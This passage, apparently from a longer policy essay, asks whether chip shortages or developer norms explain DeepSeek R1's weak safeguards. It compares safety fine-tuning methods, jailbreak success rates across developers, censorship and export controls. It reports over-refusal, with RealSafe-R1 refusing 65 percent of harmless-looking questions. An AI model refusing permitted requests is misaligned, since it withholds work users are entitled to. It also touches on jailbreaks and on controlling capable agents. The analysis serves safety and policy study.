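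Zhang and colleagues published their work in March 2025, about two months after R1 came out, but they used supervised fine-tuning, which was already standard before DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek could therefore have done something similar before the release.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the loss of reasoning altogether. During training, one calculation gives the direction in which to change the parameters for better safety, g_s, and another gives the direction for better reasoning, g_r. If the two point partly against each other, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The researchers subtract the part that conflicts:

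g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.5, 1), the corrected direction is (0, 1), which improves safety and leaves reasoning unchanged. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 93.1 percent on a mathematics test with the correction and 90.6 percent without it. Its scores on two tests of harmful answers were about the same either way, but on a test that also judges the safety of the reasoning, it scored 78.0 with the correction and 68.7 without it. The authors write that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their proof covers only small steps, and the full R1 still lost 1.3 points on general knowledge.

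Sun and colleagues trained the full R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei chips. They do not report how long this took. If their batch size of 128 counts questions, with four answers to each, every step had 512 answers, as many as in R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero took about 10 GPU-hours per step, so 500 steps would take roughly 5,000 H800 GPU-hours. That is about 3 percent of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1, or $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

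Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests often enough for a company selling a chatbot to notice. The clearest example is *RealSafe-R1*. Its developers reported no loss of reasoning, but when Sun and colleagues tested a version on harmless questions that look dangerous, it refused 65 percent of them, compared with 5 percent for the distilled model it came from. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a model using that method still refused 22 percent.

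### R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, the best-known attempt to make R1 safer, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. According to their *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the developers wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, drawing on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples include both a safe reply and reasoning about why the request is dangerous. The developers used them first for supervised training and then for reinforcement learning.

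Jackson reported that R1-Safe stayed within 1 percent of R1 on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and counterfactual writing. It blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of harmful request but only a little over 40 percent of jailbreaks. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips and claimed nearly complete success in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics.

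The developers reported these results themselves, and they had an interest in showing that Huawei's chips were good enough. Even if the results are right, R1-Safe is good evidence for only part of the argument. It suggests that DeepSeek could have made R1 refuse plain harmful requests with almost no loss of ability. But more than half of the jailbreaks still worked, so making the model resist them was harder and may reduce its abilities considerably more.

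A small drop in a benchmark score can also matter to a company in a close race. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. Losing one point would have put R1 behind o1, although few users would have noticed any difference.

### Staff, attention and release dates

Defenders of the trade-off explanation can reply that developers also run short of staff and time. Safety work requires people to write guidelines, label examples, invent jailbreaks, and check whether the model has become too cautious. DeepSeek had a small staff, and its engineers spent part of their time working around the weaknesses of the H800. The company also released R1 only 25 days after V3.

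A chip shortage could also have limited this work, because safety training takes many attempts and each one uses chips that other experiments need. But the shortage probably wasn't decisive. The last 400 steps of R1's training, the only ones that rewarded harmlessness, took roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, or about eight hours on the 512 chips DeepSeek was using. Repeating those steps twenty more times would have taken less than a week.

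A shortage of time is therefore a more likely explanation for the weak safeguards than a shortage of computing power. Yet DeepSeek had no outside shareholders and no commercial deadline in January 2025, so it could have waited a month. If it chose not to, that was because of how it ranked safety against an early release. Even a busy company decides which jobs to do first, and that decision reflects its norms, so the trade-off and norms explanations are hard to tell apart.

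### Developers compared

If a shortage of chips were the main cause, developers with plenty of them should have strong safeguards. The table combines two tests, each of which gave several companies' models the same kind of challenge. Cisco searched for jailbreaks in January 2025. Alt's test, from late 2026, used tasks that were harmless as worded but dangerous in their setting. For that test, the table gives the share of unsafe responses in chat and when controlling a robot.

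| Developer | Chips | Position | Weights | Jailbroken (Cisco) | Unsafe in chat / with robot (Alt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Restricted | Behind | Open | 100% | 2% / 80% |
| Moonshot | Restricted | Behind | Open | not tested | 12% / 80% |
| Alibaba | Restricted | Behind | Mostly open | not tested | 42% / 90% |
| Meta | Plentiful | Behind | Open for Llama | 96% | not tested |
| OpenAI | Plentiful | At the frontier | Mostly closed | 26% and 86% | at most 10% in either |
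| Anthropic | Plentiful | At the frontier | Closed | 36% | between 11% and 31% |
| xAI | Plentiful | Close behind | Mostly closed | not tested | not tested |

The newer test fits the trade-off explanation no better than the others. All three models from companies short of chips did badly with the robot, but all three are also Chinese, open-weight and behind the frontier.

Meta's result is more useful because it separates the causes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which is 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek used for V3, and on better chips. Meta had ample computing power for more refusal training, and no Chinese regulator influenced what Llama refused. Cisco still jailbroke it almost as easily as R1, so weak safeguards can occur without a shortage of chips. However, Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, so it is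 poor evidence about Meta's current models.

Meta's result is weaker evidence against the idea that developers who are behind skimp on safeguards, because Meta was also trying to catch up. It also fits the open-release explanation, but other open-weight models did much better. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted CAISI's jailbreaks far better than R1-0528, and Nvidia's Nemotron refused plain harmful requests more reliably than V4 Pro. Both came from companies with plenty of chips and were newer than Llama, so American developers may have learned to build better safeguards.

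Neither the trade-off explanation nor the norms explanation easily accounts for the differences among Chinese companies. Alibaba and Moonshot work under the same Chinese rules and American export controls as DeepSeek. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave only about a third as many unsafe answers as R1 in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, and Moonshot's Kimi did better than V4 Pro on plain harmful requests. Alibaba has a large cloud business and probably more chips than DeepSeek, but Moonshot has no such advantage, so something about DeepSeek itself must explain part of the difference.

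The evidence on xAI is only indirect. Its first large data centre opened in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, yet the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish a safety report until the following month. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI grades in the C range for their safety practices, and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba grades in the D range. The institute judged policies and disclosure as well as models, so its grades are weak evidence of how easy Grok is to jailbreak. Still, two American companies with plenty of chips scored about the same as two Chinese ones.

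### Refusals on politics

DeepSeek's political refusals are the best evidence for the norms explanation. Jackson cites an April 2025 American report that DeepSeek suppressed more than 85 percent of responses about human rights, democracy, Taiwan or Hong Kong. DeepSeek also accepted a lower score for R1 on Chinese factual questions, some of which the model refused to answer after its safety training. A company willing to sacrifice everything else for benchmark scores would not have accepted this.

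But R1 did not meet Chinese expectations very well either. Zhang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test how well it recognised risky content before and after they trained it further. Its accuracy rose by 72 points on incitement to separatism, one of the risks at the top of the Chinese standard, so it had been at most 28 percent. Accuracy rose by 28 points on violations of Chinese values in general and by 34 points on discrimination. In a separate test, R1's refusal rate for sexist requests rose by 69 points, so it had refused at most 31 percent of them before the training.

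The multiple-choice questions tested whether R1 could recognise a risk, not whether it would refuse to discuss it, so R1 may have behaved better in conversation than its scores suggest. DeepSeek could also rely on the filter on its hosted service to satisfy regulators. Even so, the results do not fit the simplest explanation based on norms, that R1 was carefully trained to a Chinese standard and failed only American tests. DeepSeek seems to have given more attention to political content than to weapons or malware, but it does not seem to have trained R1 thoroughly to refuse either.

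### Better safeguards while chips stayed short

DeepSeek's safeguards improved in 2026 while the company was still short of computing power. Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version, and SemiAnalysis concluded in October that DeepSeek still could not buy the computing power it needed. The shortage therefore did not make better refusals impossible.

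DeepSeek was also changing in other ways. It raised its first outside money in June, began preparing to list its shares, and paid for an independent evaluation. New investors and business customers care about a company's reputation, which fits the norms explanation if norms include what the market expects. The money may also have paid for more safety staff, which fits the attention-based version of the trade-off explanation. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much each of these influences mattered.

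The improvement was also uneven, because adaptive jailbreaks still worked well. R1-Safe had the same weakness. DeepSeek may have fixed the problems that needed few resources, and a shortage of chips or people may still limit its work on the harder ones.

### Shortcuts at the front

Companies with the most chips have also shortened safety testing or weakened safety commitments. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from several months to a few days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Less than a year later, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development.

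Competition can explain these decisions, but a shortage of chips can't. In the racing model, a leader with a close rival has to take risks, however capable it is. The leaders' behaviour therefore supports the trade-off explanation's claim about racing but weakens its claim about computing power.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI was shortening tests of models that already had fairly firm refusals, whereas DeepSeek released R1 without publishing any safety evaluation. Both leading companies also slowed their work for safety reasons in November 2026, which a developer in an all-out race would not do.

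### Projects further behind or in secret

DeepSeek was months behind the frontier, worked largely in public and sold access to its models. Each gave it a reason to improve its safeguards. Outsiders could download R1 and publish its failures within days, and customers could choose a competitor with a better reputation.

A secret project would have no such critics. Its rivals would not know how advanced it was, so it would better fit the version of the racing model in which each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. A project that was years behind might take great risks to catch up, or it might give up the race and have no reason to hurry. DeepSeek's history offers no evidence for either outcome.

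The cost estimates don't apply to such a project either, because they concern refusals, which a developer can teach with a few thousand examples. Keeping a very capable agent under human control is a different problem, and nobody knows whether a solution would reduce the agent's ability by 1 percent or by half. If the reduction were large, k in the racing model would be large too, and a shortage of computing power could matter much more than it did for R1.

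### Whether export controls help or harm safety

Amodei set out the best-known case for the controls in January 2025, in an essay that the online forum LessWrong republished as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive around 2026 or 2027. He thought well-enforced controls would determine whether China could build it as soon as the United States. He saw DeepSeek's low costs as part of an existing trend, not as proof that the controls had failed.

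That argument is mostly about national power. In April 2025, Amodei added a safety argument in another essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that if democracies were a year or two ahead, they could use part of that lead to learn what happens inside their models before building much more powerful ones. The racing model supports this argument as long as everyone knows the size of the gap between the teams. With an enmity of 0.8, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety from 0.125 to 0.75.

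Critics doubt that the controls produce such a gap. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* claims only that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop language models from improving. If the critics are right, the controls provide little extra time for safety. DeepSeek's lag stayed at roughly eight months from V3 to V4, which gives the critics some support, though the lag might have shrunk without the controls.

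Another concern is that the controls make followers less careful. In the racing model, this happens when teams know only their own capability. In that case, reducing the follower's capability from 1.4 to 0.9 lowers its safety from 0.78 to 0.50. DeepSeek's record offers little support for this concern because refusal training needed so few chips, but the concern could apply to precautions that need more.

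The controls could also increase enmity. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If the controls widen the gap to 0.4 but double enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.5. Whether this happens depends on how governments and companies react, which the model can't predict.

Amodei's argument has a further difficulty, because the leader in the model worries about the next team, whatever its nationality. OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google, and controls on exports to China do not slow them. A wide lead over DeepSeek would give OpenAI time for safety only if the American companies agreed to use that lead together, or if their government made them.
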